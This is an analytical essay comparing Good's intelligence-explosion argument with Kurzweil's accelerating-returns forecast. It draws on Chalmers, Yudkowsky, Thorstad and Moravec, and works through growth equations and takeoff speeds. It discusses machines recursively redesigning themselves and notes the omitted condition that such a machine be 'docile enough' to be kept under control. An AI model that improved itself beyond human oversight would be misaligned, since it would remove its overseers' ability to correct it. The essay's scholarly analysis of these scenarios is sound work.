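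The result depends on how one measures intelligence. If three successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale, each scores ten times as high as the one before. On a logarithmic version of that scale they score 1, 2 and 3, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can make the argument fail, and restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

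For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. G can be any ability that improves the ability to create systems with more of it, such as programming. H is an ability or trait people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If H rises whenever G rises far enough, an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in scientific reasoning. This is close to Good's 1959 machine, which needed only to be good at design. Anyone using this version has to check the link to G separately for each H. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

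The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that his definitions already exclude shrinking gains, since a machine joins the series only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed amount. That is logically correct, but it does not show that the next machine in the series will exist. Chalmers agrees that this is open to question and calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue".

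Chalmers also reports a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. Superteachers would therefore train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The parody follows Good's wording closely, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that machine designers, unlike teachers, may change the "brain" itself, but Good's wording does not establish that they can.

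### Yudkowsky and the returns on reinvestment

Chalmers treats the proportionality thesis as either true or false, whereas Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how large the returns are in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A machine can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more effectively. Yudkowsky calls the resulting gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He separates this question from general technological speedup. For example, the economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy of emulated human brains that doubles in size every few months, although no mind in it is smarter than a person.

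Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

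Yudkowsky does not argue that minds behave like uranium, but k makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a gain in intelligence of a given percentage leads to a next gain k times as large. The shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent has a k of one half. Proportionality requires a k of at least 1. He describes three positions:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step of progress. If work w yields an improvement of only log(w), reinvesting that improvement adds almost nothing. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, the first round returns 9.97 and the second 9.98.
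- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. Machines would raise its growth rate gradually, and no single machine would contribute more than a tiny share of all research.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** People have never been able to spend the proceeds of farming or science on larger brains or faster neurons. A machine could make the equivalent changes to itself, and could make some of them quickly by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers.

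Yudkowsky supports the third position with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to reach. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns the difficulty of improving brains through natural selection, which could be quite different from the difficulty for a machine working on software.

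Fermi could predict when his pile would become self-sustaining because he understood uranium and neutrons. Nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem. Good had treated it as settled when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Thorstad's objection and a reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers gives very little evidence for proportionality. As his main example, Chalmers suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

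Thorstad replies that one case cannot show what happens over a long series of improvements, and that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" does not fix the example, because Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all, and his own may have been far above average.

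Thorstad also gives a reason to expect proportionality to fail. Research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He considers this a property of the problem rather than of whoever works on it, so it would still hold if a machine did the research. A very capable machine might get through the easy improvements faster than people would, and then face the hard ones. Even a slight decline in the return on each round would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

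The objection undermines Chalmers's example, but it does not show that returns fall fast enough to prevent an explosion. Even if they do, Chalmers can still argue that a machine that thinks much faster can achieve a great deal without being much more intelligent. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project.

Progress also need not slow as problems get harder, if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of the research workforce takes one and a half times as much work as the last. The doubled workforce still finishes it in three-quarters of the time. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work, progress slows. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on the returns to research, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence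 for software as inconclusive.

A machine workforce could grow quickly because software is easy to copy. The forum post *rebooting the singularity*, which introduces a reply by Tom Davidson and a co-author to Thorstad and other critics, led to a debate about how much copies would add. The co-author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. A laboratory that hires more people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy is as good as Ava. A commenter answers that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people.

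Even if copying works as well as Davidson's co-author expects, it directly increases only the amount of research. Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. A vast workforce of machines at Ava's level would lead to that outcome only if their research produced more intelligent machines, and Thorstad's concern about diminishing returns applies to that research too.

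## How Kurzweil quoted Good, and how readers merged the two arguments

Kurzweil quotes the best-known paragraph of Good's argument in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, and the later part of his forecast depends on machines that improve their own designs. But he presents such machines as something the law of accelerating returns already predicts, not as a separate reason to expect a Singularity. Other writers use the word "singularity" for both arguments, so readers can easily think that Good and Kurzweil made the same case.

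### Good in *The Singularity Is Near*

The section that gives the book its title opens with three quotations, the last of them from Good (page 22). Kurzweil quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his argument that such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. He ends the quotation with the claim that the first such machine is the last invention "that man need ever make". Good's sentence continues after a comma, with the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil replaces the comma with a full stop and does not mark the omission.

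The cut makes a conditional claim look unconditional. Kurzweil could easily have found the missing words in Vinge's 1993 paper, which he quotes just above Good. But he was probably not trying to hide the problem of control. The Vinge quotation ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and later in the book Kurzweil writes that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled".

Other writers end the quotation at the same word. Yudkowsky does so in his 2013 paper on the returns to reinvestment, also without marking the cut, although he has written a great deal about how to make advanced AI safe. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a 2013 book, writes that people almost always leave out the condition. They also leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent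 machine early. Barrat himself first ends the quotation where Kurzweil does, but he marks the cut with an ellipsis and gives the rest a little later.

Good appears again on page 23, in a short history of the word "singularity". In one sentence, Kurzweil says that Good wrote in the 1960s of an explosion that comes from intelligent machines designing their next generation "without human intervention". This summary is loose, because Good's 1965 definition requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work, not merely an intelligent one. Good also does not say in that paragraph whether people would take part in the design work, and in his 1959 version people put the machine to work themselves.

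Kurzweil's history begins with von Neumann's remark, followed by Good and Vinge. Kurzweil also lists his own earlier books, two by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, Damien Broderick's *The Spike* and the writings of John Smart. These writers disagreed about what would cause the event. Vinge expected it to come mainly from minds greater than ours, Broderick wrote about an extreme phase of technological acceleration, and Smart had a theory about the "compression" of matter, energy, space and time. Good never used the word "singularity", as Barrat points out, but in this list his explosion looks like an early description of the event all the others were predicting. Kurzweil acknowledges the variety, writing that for him the Singularity "has many faces".

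On page 24, Kurzweil uses Good's reasoning without naming him. He asks what a thousand scientists could achieve if each were a thousand times as intelligent as today's scientists and worked a thousand times as fast. He answers that they would invent technology to make themselves more intelligent still, and would change their own thought processes to think even faster. Once scientists are a million times as intelligent and a million times as fast, an hour would bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so that figure counts only the gain in speed and leaves out the gain in intelligence.

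The passage also replaces Good's machines, which leave human intelligence far behind, with scientists who have "primarily nonbiological brains" and upgrade themselves. This fits Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with their technology.

Kurzweil then lists more than thirty principles. The first is that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. About halfway through the list, he discusses machines that can redesign themselves. On page 28, he writes that their cycle of self-improvement will become faster and faster, which is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for the accelerating rate of paradigm shifts.

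This is his clearest statement of how the two arguments are related. Good infers the explosion from what a superior designer could do, whereas Kurzweil infers it from a trend that began long before there were machines. But the formula specifies only a rate that doubles every decade, not who or what does the designing. Human engineers with better tools could satisfy it, and machines that redesigned themselves would satisfy it only if they happened to double the rate every decade. So "exactly" is too strong. The formula predicts continued acceleration, and self-improving machines are one way that could happen.

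Kurzweil also relies on self-improving machines to keep change accelerating after people can no longer follow it. But he expects those machines because of the trend, so his argument is circular unless there is separate support for either the machines or the trend. The historical record supports the trend only for a period when people did the designing. To extend it beyond that period, Kurzweil needs something like Good's argument, including its unstated premise that improvements do not become too hard to find.

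The first chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which Charles Darwin makes Good's point. On page 31, Darwin says that a machine more intelligent than people should be able to design its own next generation. Molly, a woman living in 2004, replies that people already use machines to design machines. Darwin answers that human designers still guide them, and that machines at the human level would no longer need that guidance. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, thinks this sounds like a "precarious runaway phenomenon". Darwin replies, "Basically, that's what evolution is." Giving the argument to Darwin presents self-improving machines as one more stage of evolution, which the law of accelerating returns already covers.

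Much later in the book, a passage called "Runaway AI" describes machines that understand and improve their own designs in ever shorter cycles. Kurzweil accepts the logic but expects a delay before the runaway begins. He says each cycle is shorter than the last because that is the nature of any evolutionary process, so he is again using his law to explain the acceleration.

In note 160 to the passage, Kurzweil credits two other writers. Max More describes superintelligent machines that people first harness for their own benefit and that "soon leave us behind". Broderick describes a "seed AI", a program that might run very slowly on limited hardware until it designed something better. Neither the passage nor the note mentions Good, although he had written in his 1965 paragraph that human intelligence would be "left far behind". More and Broderick were among the expert readers whom Kurzweil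 thanks at the front of the book, and he cites both essays from his own website. He may have credited the versions of the idea he knew best.

The same part of the book opens with another idea that Good had used. It gives the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 description of Turing's comparison between minds and a nuclear pile, in which little happens below a "critical" size. Good had guessed in his 1959 paper that mechanical brains would have a critical size too, but Kurzweil's readers see the comparison credited to Turing.

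### The books of 1999 and 2024

Six years earlier, Kurzweil had asked in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* whether an intelligence can create another "more intelligent than itself". Good's argument depends on the answer. The next question in the book's table of contents is whether people are more intelligent than the evolutionary process that created them. If a slow, blind process could produce brains more intelligent than itself, perhaps people can build machines more intelligent than they are. That comparison supports the first step, from people to a superior machine, but it gives no reason to think that the machine would produce a superior successor, and then another.

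The book's reading list includes Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin Among the Machines", which may have given Kurzweil the idea of making Darwin the speaker in 2005.

Good's mechanism is more prominent in the 2024 book. Wink's reading notes list Good and the intelligence explosion, followed immediately by "FOOM", AI researchers' joking name for a very sudden rise in ability. They also record that the gap that matters most for reaching the Singularity is in AI's ability to develop its own software. The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, quotes Kurzweil as explaining that because computers work much faster than people, taking people out of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress".

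That reason is much closer to Good's argument than to the chart of computing prices. The speed-up would come from replacing human designers with machines and could happen even if hardware prices stayed flat. Self-design was one of more than thirty principles in 2005, but by 2024 Kurzweil was treating software that writes software as the main thing still missing.

### One word for two arguments

Some of the people who knew Good's argument best helped to merge the terms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) begins with Good's proposal that machines would become intelligent enough to improve themselves. It states that Good called this the intelligence explosion and that later authors have called it the "technological singularity" or "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil's 2005 book and Vinge's 1993 paper as examples.

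That describes Vinge reasonably well but fits Kurzweil less well, because Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the pace of change rather than by Good's explosion.

Yudkowsky and colleagues give the two ideas one name but do not adopt Kurzweil's argument. They say they do not know when an intelligence explosion will occur, and they suspect that AI is mainly a software problem that needs new insight, not a hardware problem that will "fall to Moore's Law". On the first page of their paper, they reject the kind of evidence that Kurzweil used for his dates, though someone who read only the abstract would think that they and Kurzweil were defending the same thesis. They published the paper through the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

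Chalmers similarly titles his 2010 analysis of Good's argument "The Singularity", and opens it by saying that people now often call the intelligence explosion by that name. Encyclopedia entries on the technological singularity also present Good's explosion as a version of the singularity hypothesis. Barrat lists Good's definition first among three well-developed definitions of the Singularity, then says that Good never used the term.

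These writers mostly borrow the word and keep Good's reasoning intact. Journalists sometimes go further and merge his argument with Kurzweil's. According to The New Republic, Good was thinking in 1965 about a coming intelligence explosion "that Kurzweil would later name the Singularity". The sentence omits Vinge, who had already used the word for that kind of event. According to the same review, Kurzweil noticed in the 1980s that computing was getting cheaper even faster than Moore's law implied, and concluded that this process was leading rapidly to the explosion Good had foreseen.

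In that account, Good's explosion follows from falling prices as the next step in the same trend. But Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at design, and falling prices don't guarantee one, however low they go. The same review also defines the Singularity as the merging of human and artificial intelligence, so its readers find one name used for two quite different outcomes, in which people either become part of a greater intelligence or are left far behind by machines.

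Kurzweil's first chapter makes this reading easy. In it, he puts Good's paragraph under the heading "The Singularity Is Near", lists Good among the people who wrote about the Singularity, and describes self-improving machines as a result of the general trend. A reviewer who read only that chapter could reasonably conclude that Kurzweil had renamed Good's idea and worked out when it would happen.

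### Writers who kept the arguments apart

In the best-known attempt to separate the two arguments, Yudkowsky (2007) divided discussions of the Singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
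| Event horizon | Technology will soon produce minds greater than ours, and the future will then be different in kind. | Nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so that future is completely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has improved can improve the technology further, which creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level. | Good, Yudkowsky |

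Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can make that forecast if such minds are unpredictable, and it will underestimate progress if they improve themselves at the speed of transistors. Predicting an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, because it means forecasting a rapid rise in intelligence after greater minds appear.

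The example fits Kurzweil closely. His 1999 book has a chapter set in 2099, and in 2005 he wrote that by the end of the century machine intelligence would be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than human intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". Three years after that complaint, he was first author of the paper that said later writers had called Good's explosion the Singularity. Even someone who cared about the distinction could find the shared word convenient in a short introduction.

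Yudkowsky's three schools are better for classifying arguments than people. Kurzweil accepts the core claim about feedback (page 28). He also borrows Vinge's event horizon, but thinks people can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond it. In the passage Kurzweil quotes on pages 21 and 22, Vinge predicts that greater minds will create still greater ones in less and less time, which is the core of the intelligence explosion. The labels are therefore most useful for identifying which premise a forecast depends on. Kurzweil's 2045 date, for example, depends on smooth curves.

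Yudkowsky also objects to definitions that contain no argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Every process that speeds up and then slows down has such a moment, so the definition gives no reason to expect anything in particular. He is even more annoyed by people who read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, miss all three arguments, and conclude that some nerds expect an apocalypse.

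Later surveys kept the distinction. *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject, lists the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change as separate concepts, and puts Kurzweil under the last. Vinge sorted forecasts by how long the transition would take. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) list *The Singularity Is Near* under "soft takeoff", as opposed to "hard takeoff". In a soft takeoff, the change takes years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. Vinge counts both kinds as a Singularity, so readers still have to check which one an author means.

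Yudkowsky reports in the 2013 paper that several people had written formulas for sharp increases in economic or technological growth, but Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey of mathematical models found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Sandberg thought modeling one might be both the most important problem and the hardest, because a model would need some way to bound what superhuman minds could do and how fast they could grow.

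The equations in Kurzweil's appendix track computing power, knowledge and spending. They can produce very fast growth, but they have no variable for a designer's intelligence or for the intelligence of a machine that designer could build. Chalmers's proportionality thesis relates those two quantities but gives no timescale. A formula for faster growth therefore cannot serve as a model of Good's process, even if both produce a steep curve.

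Yudkowsky also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up, and he notes that people now often call the speed-up a "Singularity". For a compact overview of the explosion, he recommends a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import".

### The case for a single argument

There are still good reasons to treat the two ideas together. On page 28, Kurzweil describes one long process in which each generation of tools helps create the next. Stone tools, writing and computers all increased what people could invent. Machines that design machines would continue this process, with less human work in each cycle. On this view, Good described the latest stage of the process Kurzweil described.

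*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay that defends Good's argument, considers the similar view that Good's explosion is just part of a much larger one "that has been happening for a long time". The essay concedes that this view is arguable and that the broader use of the term is meaningful, but keeps to Good's narrower use. It also mentions Kurzweil's extrapolations as an argument that people can build general AI, and sets them aside before discussing what such an AI would do next.

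The broader definition, which calls both periods one explosion, is harmless as long as nobody uses it to treat evidence about one period as evidence about the other. The historical record shows how quickly technology improved while the human brain stayed much the same, whereas Good's argument concerns a period when the designers themselves improve. Extrapolating from the record might underestimate progress in that period, because better designers could make better use of every tool. It might also overestimate progress, if the easy discoveries are gone by then, and the broader definition doesn't help anyone decide between these possibilities.

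The two arguments are distinct but can also be combined. Cheaper computing makes the first capable machine easier to build, and it may strengthen the feedback afterwards. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that if software is the bottleneck, there could be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solves it, and people could then run many copies of the new AI at high speed. Writers can therefore accept that the kind of trend Kurzweil measures could strengthen the kind of explosion Good predicted, even if they do not think the trend will produce AI on its own.

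Used this way, the arguments form a chain. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that cheap computing will lead to human-level AI this century, and a 50 percent chance that such an AI would set off an intelligence explosion. The chance of an explosion by this route is then 40 percent, lower than either figure. Two independent arguments for one conclusion would make it more likely than either would alone. Readers who treat Kurzweil's charts and Good's reasoning as separate proofs of an explosion may therefore become more confident in it when they should become less confident.

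### When a rebuttal seems to answer both

The shared name also makes it hard to tell what a critic has refuted. The most important objections in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, about proportionality and the growing difficulty of research, concern Good's and Chalmers's arguments. But many people will take the title as an answer to Kurzweil, because popular works by him and Vinge brought the singularity to a wide public.

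Someone who wants to use these objections against Kurzweil has to check each one again. Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example does not apply to the price of computing, because Kurzweil's chart does not assume that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately better design. The point about research getting harder does apply, but differently, because the falling prices on the chart already include the effect of that difficulty. Engineers had to solve harder and harder problems during the twentieth century, and computing still became cheaper, partly because the industry put far more money and people into it.

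The objection becomes a problem for Kurzweil if the supply of money and people stops growing fast enough to offset the difficulty it describes. It also counts against the equations in his appendix, which leave that difficulty out. So a reader could accept everything Thorstad says about research and still expect a dollar to buy far more computing in 2045. That reader would have more reason to doubt the account on page 28 of machines redesigning themselves faster and faster.

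People can also make the reverse mistake of treating doubts about Kurzweil's timetable as a refutation of Good's argument, which is conditional and gives no date. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, criticised the timetable in an essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near". Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that hardware trends would deliver AI and still warned that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. If chips stopped getting cheaper, their point about a glut of hardware would no longer hold, but they could still argue that an AI able to do AI research would find ways to improve its own software.

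## Why the two mechanisms imply different speeds

Good and Kurzweil both describe a feedback loop. In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge improves computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. The two arguments imply different speeds because they differ on how strong the feedback is and on who does the research. Better tools don't make human researchers think faster, but machine researchers would speed up whenever somebody improved the chips they ran on.

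The choice of mechanism changes a forecast greatly, even when the starting figures are the same. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers, computing per dollar doubles about 21 times in the 16 years from 2029 to 2045, with the doubling time shrinking only from ten months to eight. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, starting from ten months, the same 21 doublings would take about 20 months.

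### The strength of the feedback

Let W be the stock of technical knowledge, and suppose that it grows according to

dW/dt = kW^a,

where k is a constant and the exponent a measures the strength of the feedback. When W doubles, the yearly addition to it becomes 2^a times as large. The next doubling needs twice as much new knowledge, so it takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the last one. In the table, the first doubling always takes ten years.

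| Exponent a | Second doubling | Third doubling | W reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 years | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 9.3 years | 8.7 years | 149 years |
| 1.5 | 7.1 years | 5 years | 34 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 20 years |

If the exponent a is below 1, knowledge (W) keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At a = 0.5, W eventually grows as the square of time. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and a higher exponent gives hyperbolic growth.

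Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that the infinity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent equals 1. With an exponent of 1.01 and a first doubling of ten years, growth would reach infinity after about 1,450 years. Growth can therefore be strictly hyperbolic and still look exponential for centuries. The formula gives a fast takeoff only if the exponent is well above 1 or the first doubling time is already short.

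The exponent could also be below 1. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. If skill at designing machines behaves like skill at chess, better machines would add little to the speed of progress. But much depends on the scale, because each extra 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds.

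### The equations Kurzweil rejected

Kurzweil considered stronger feedback than he used. On page 495 of the 2005 book, in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he calls it "clearly conservative" to make the growth of knowledge merely proportional to knowledge, again because innovations multiply instead of adding up. He then tries dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1. If W starts at zero, the solution is

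W = −ln(1 − t·ln C)/ln C,

which rises slowly at first and reaches infinity at t = 1/ln C. He adds that even the "modest" dW/dt = W² has a mathematical singularity, and so does W^a for any a above 1.

Kurzweil sets all of these aside because matter and energy are finite and because a double exponential fits the trends so far. He had discussed the question with Moravec and Vinge before the book came out. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes him as saying that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify in theory, but that he could justify a logarithmic term from the value of networks. That term gives the equation at the end of Kurzweil's appendix, dW/dt = W + W·ln W.

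This equation is close to the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec gives its exact solution as exp(e^t − 1) when W starts at 1. Kurzweil prints exp(e^t), which has the same shape but solves a slightly different equation. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. Growth in Kurzweil's Singularity therefore stays finite only if a network is worth n·log(n) and not slightly more.

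His first reason is weaker than it looks, because finite matter and energy rule out only the end of a hyperbolic curve, not the years before it. They also rule out the later part of a double exponential, which eventually passes any finite limit. Sandberg describes economists who use a similar argument to choose their equations. They require that knowledge not become infinite at a finite date, which excludes exponents above 1, and that it not start from zero at a finite date, which excludes exponents below 1, so only exponential growth is left. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time, since it can be accurate for a long period and then fail when something outside the model intervenes.

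A hyperbolic curve can describe past growth well even though it eventually predicts infinity, and world population may be an example. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so population grows hyperbolically, in proportion to its own square. Several researchers found that this kind of curve fitted the historical record well until about 1970, when population growth fell below it. One explanation that Sandberg reports is that parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each.

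### Curves that start out alike

Kurzweil's second reason is that the data match a double exponential, but this is not decisive because the data also match a hyperbolic curve. The three curves below start at the same value, e (about 2.7), and grow at the same initial rate.

| t | Exponential, e^(1+t) | Double exponential, exp(e^t) | Hyperbolic, e/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
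| 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 15.2 | no finite value |

Halfway to the time when it becomes infinite, the hyperbolic curve is less than 5 percent above the double exponential. This is because, for small t, the logarithm of the double exponential is 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 and so on, and that of the hyperbolic curve is 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/3 and so on. On a logarithmic chart, the curves therefore begin at the same height with the same slope and the same upward bend. They differ only in how fast the bend increases, which is very hard to estimate from scattered data.

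Kurzweil's own computing curve shows how much this matters. If S is calculations per second per $1,000 and K is a constant, the formula

S = K/(2039.4 − year)^26.3

gives the same values as his fitted curve in 1900, 1950 and 2000. In between, the two stay within a factor of two of each other, while S itself grows about 250 trillion-fold. This formula is hyperbolic, with an exponent a of only about 1.04, and it reaches infinity in 2039. Twentieth-century prices therefore give little reason to prefer the double exponential.

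Later prices are more informative because by 2023 the hyperbolic formula gives a value about two thousand times higher than Kurzweil's. The straighter trend in his 2024 book fits neither formula. But that trend, like the earlier one, comes from a period when people did most of the research.

### When the researchers are machines

In Kurzweil's equation for double exponential growth, dW/dt = c₂NV, computing power V rises with knowledge W, but the resources N grow exponentially with time, independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why N doesn't depend on knowledge too. If better knowledge makes the economy richer, it should also increase the resources available for research.

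The question becomes more pressing once machines do the research, because the supply of researchers then depends on technology. Suppose N grows in proportion to knowledge, so that N = c₅W. With V = c₁W, as before, Kurzweil's equation becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₅W².

Growth is now hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2. The only change is that N follows knowledge instead of the calendar.

If N grows as any power of W, even a very small one, the total exponent is above 1 and W reaches infinity at a finite date. If N grows only as 1 + ln W, the result is Kurzweil's own W + W·ln W, under which W stays finite at every date. Sandberg's statement that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would lead to infinity at a finite date is therefore slightly too broad. To derive Good's explosion from Kurzweil's equations, someone has to argue that the machine workforce would grow roughly in step with knowledge.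 Shortages of factories, electricity or money could prevent that.

Moravec had found nearly the same result in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W, and added a constant contribution from people. This gives dW/dt = W² + 1, whose solution is W = tan t.

Another of his models better explains why it matters who does the research. In it, each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so V = e^W. If a constant number of people do all the research at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a pace proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t, which reaches infinity at t = 0. When people and computers both contribute, growth looks exponential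 for a long time and then turns sharply upward.

An exponential record therefore has at least two possible explanations. In Kurzweil's simplest model, computing power already sets the pace of discovery, so replacing the remaining people with computers leaves the growth curve unchanged. Replacing them does change the curve's shape in Moravec's model, where people set the pace. Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But growth still reached infinity in finite time when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and he had to weaken it to V = W before growth became exponential.

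In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. He imagines Intel's engineers working either with computers from 1998 or with sealed computers from 2018 whose design they could not study. If computing power determined the speed of their research, progress should slow drastically in the first case and accelerate sharply in the second. Yudkowsky, who did not work at Intel, guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen in the first case and seventeen in the second. A commenter, who did not work there either, objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more on computers.

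He then imagines that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, are software running on the chips the engineers design. If chips double in speed after eighteen months, the next eighteen months of thinking takes nine calendar months. In symbols, if y is the total time the engineers have experienced, then dy/dt = e^y, so y reaches infinity at a finite date. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these engineers progress 64 times as fast, but would make little difference to human engineers.

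The record so far fits both "chips double every eighteen months" and "chips double after every eighteen months of researchers' thinking", because researchers have always thought at the same speed. Yudkowsky prefers the second version, arguing that research causes the improvement, rather than the passing of time. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the model was very stark and left out what even the simplest growth models include.

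In a growth model by Hanson, which Sandberg summarises, machines that can replace human workers become cheaper until firms buy them in large numbers. The economy then grows at least ten times faster and doubles in months instead of years. But Hanson does not assume that faster economic growth speeds up technical progress, so growth stays exponential at the new rate. Machine researchers could likewise cause a single large increase in the rate of progress without making each later doubling shorter than the last.

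### Good's loop, generation by generation

Good gave no timescale for his loop, so his argument is compatible with several speeds. If the first ultraintelligent machine takes 12 months to design its successor and each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, the redesigns take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. The total for n redesigns is 24 × (1 − 2^−n) months, which is less than 24 months however many there are. If instead every redesign takes 12 months and improves the machine by the same factor, growth is only exponential.

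Whether each redesign takes less time than the last depends on how much harder it is. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and produces a machine that thinks twice as fast. That machine will finish the next redesign in 6 months if it is equally hard, but will need 12 months if it takes twice as much thinking.

Chalmers calls the fastest case a "speed explosion". For the shortest version, he cites a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. Once AIs do the research, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens with the same question of what happens when computer-based AIs do the research. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky has since marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses its argument from hardware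 trends.

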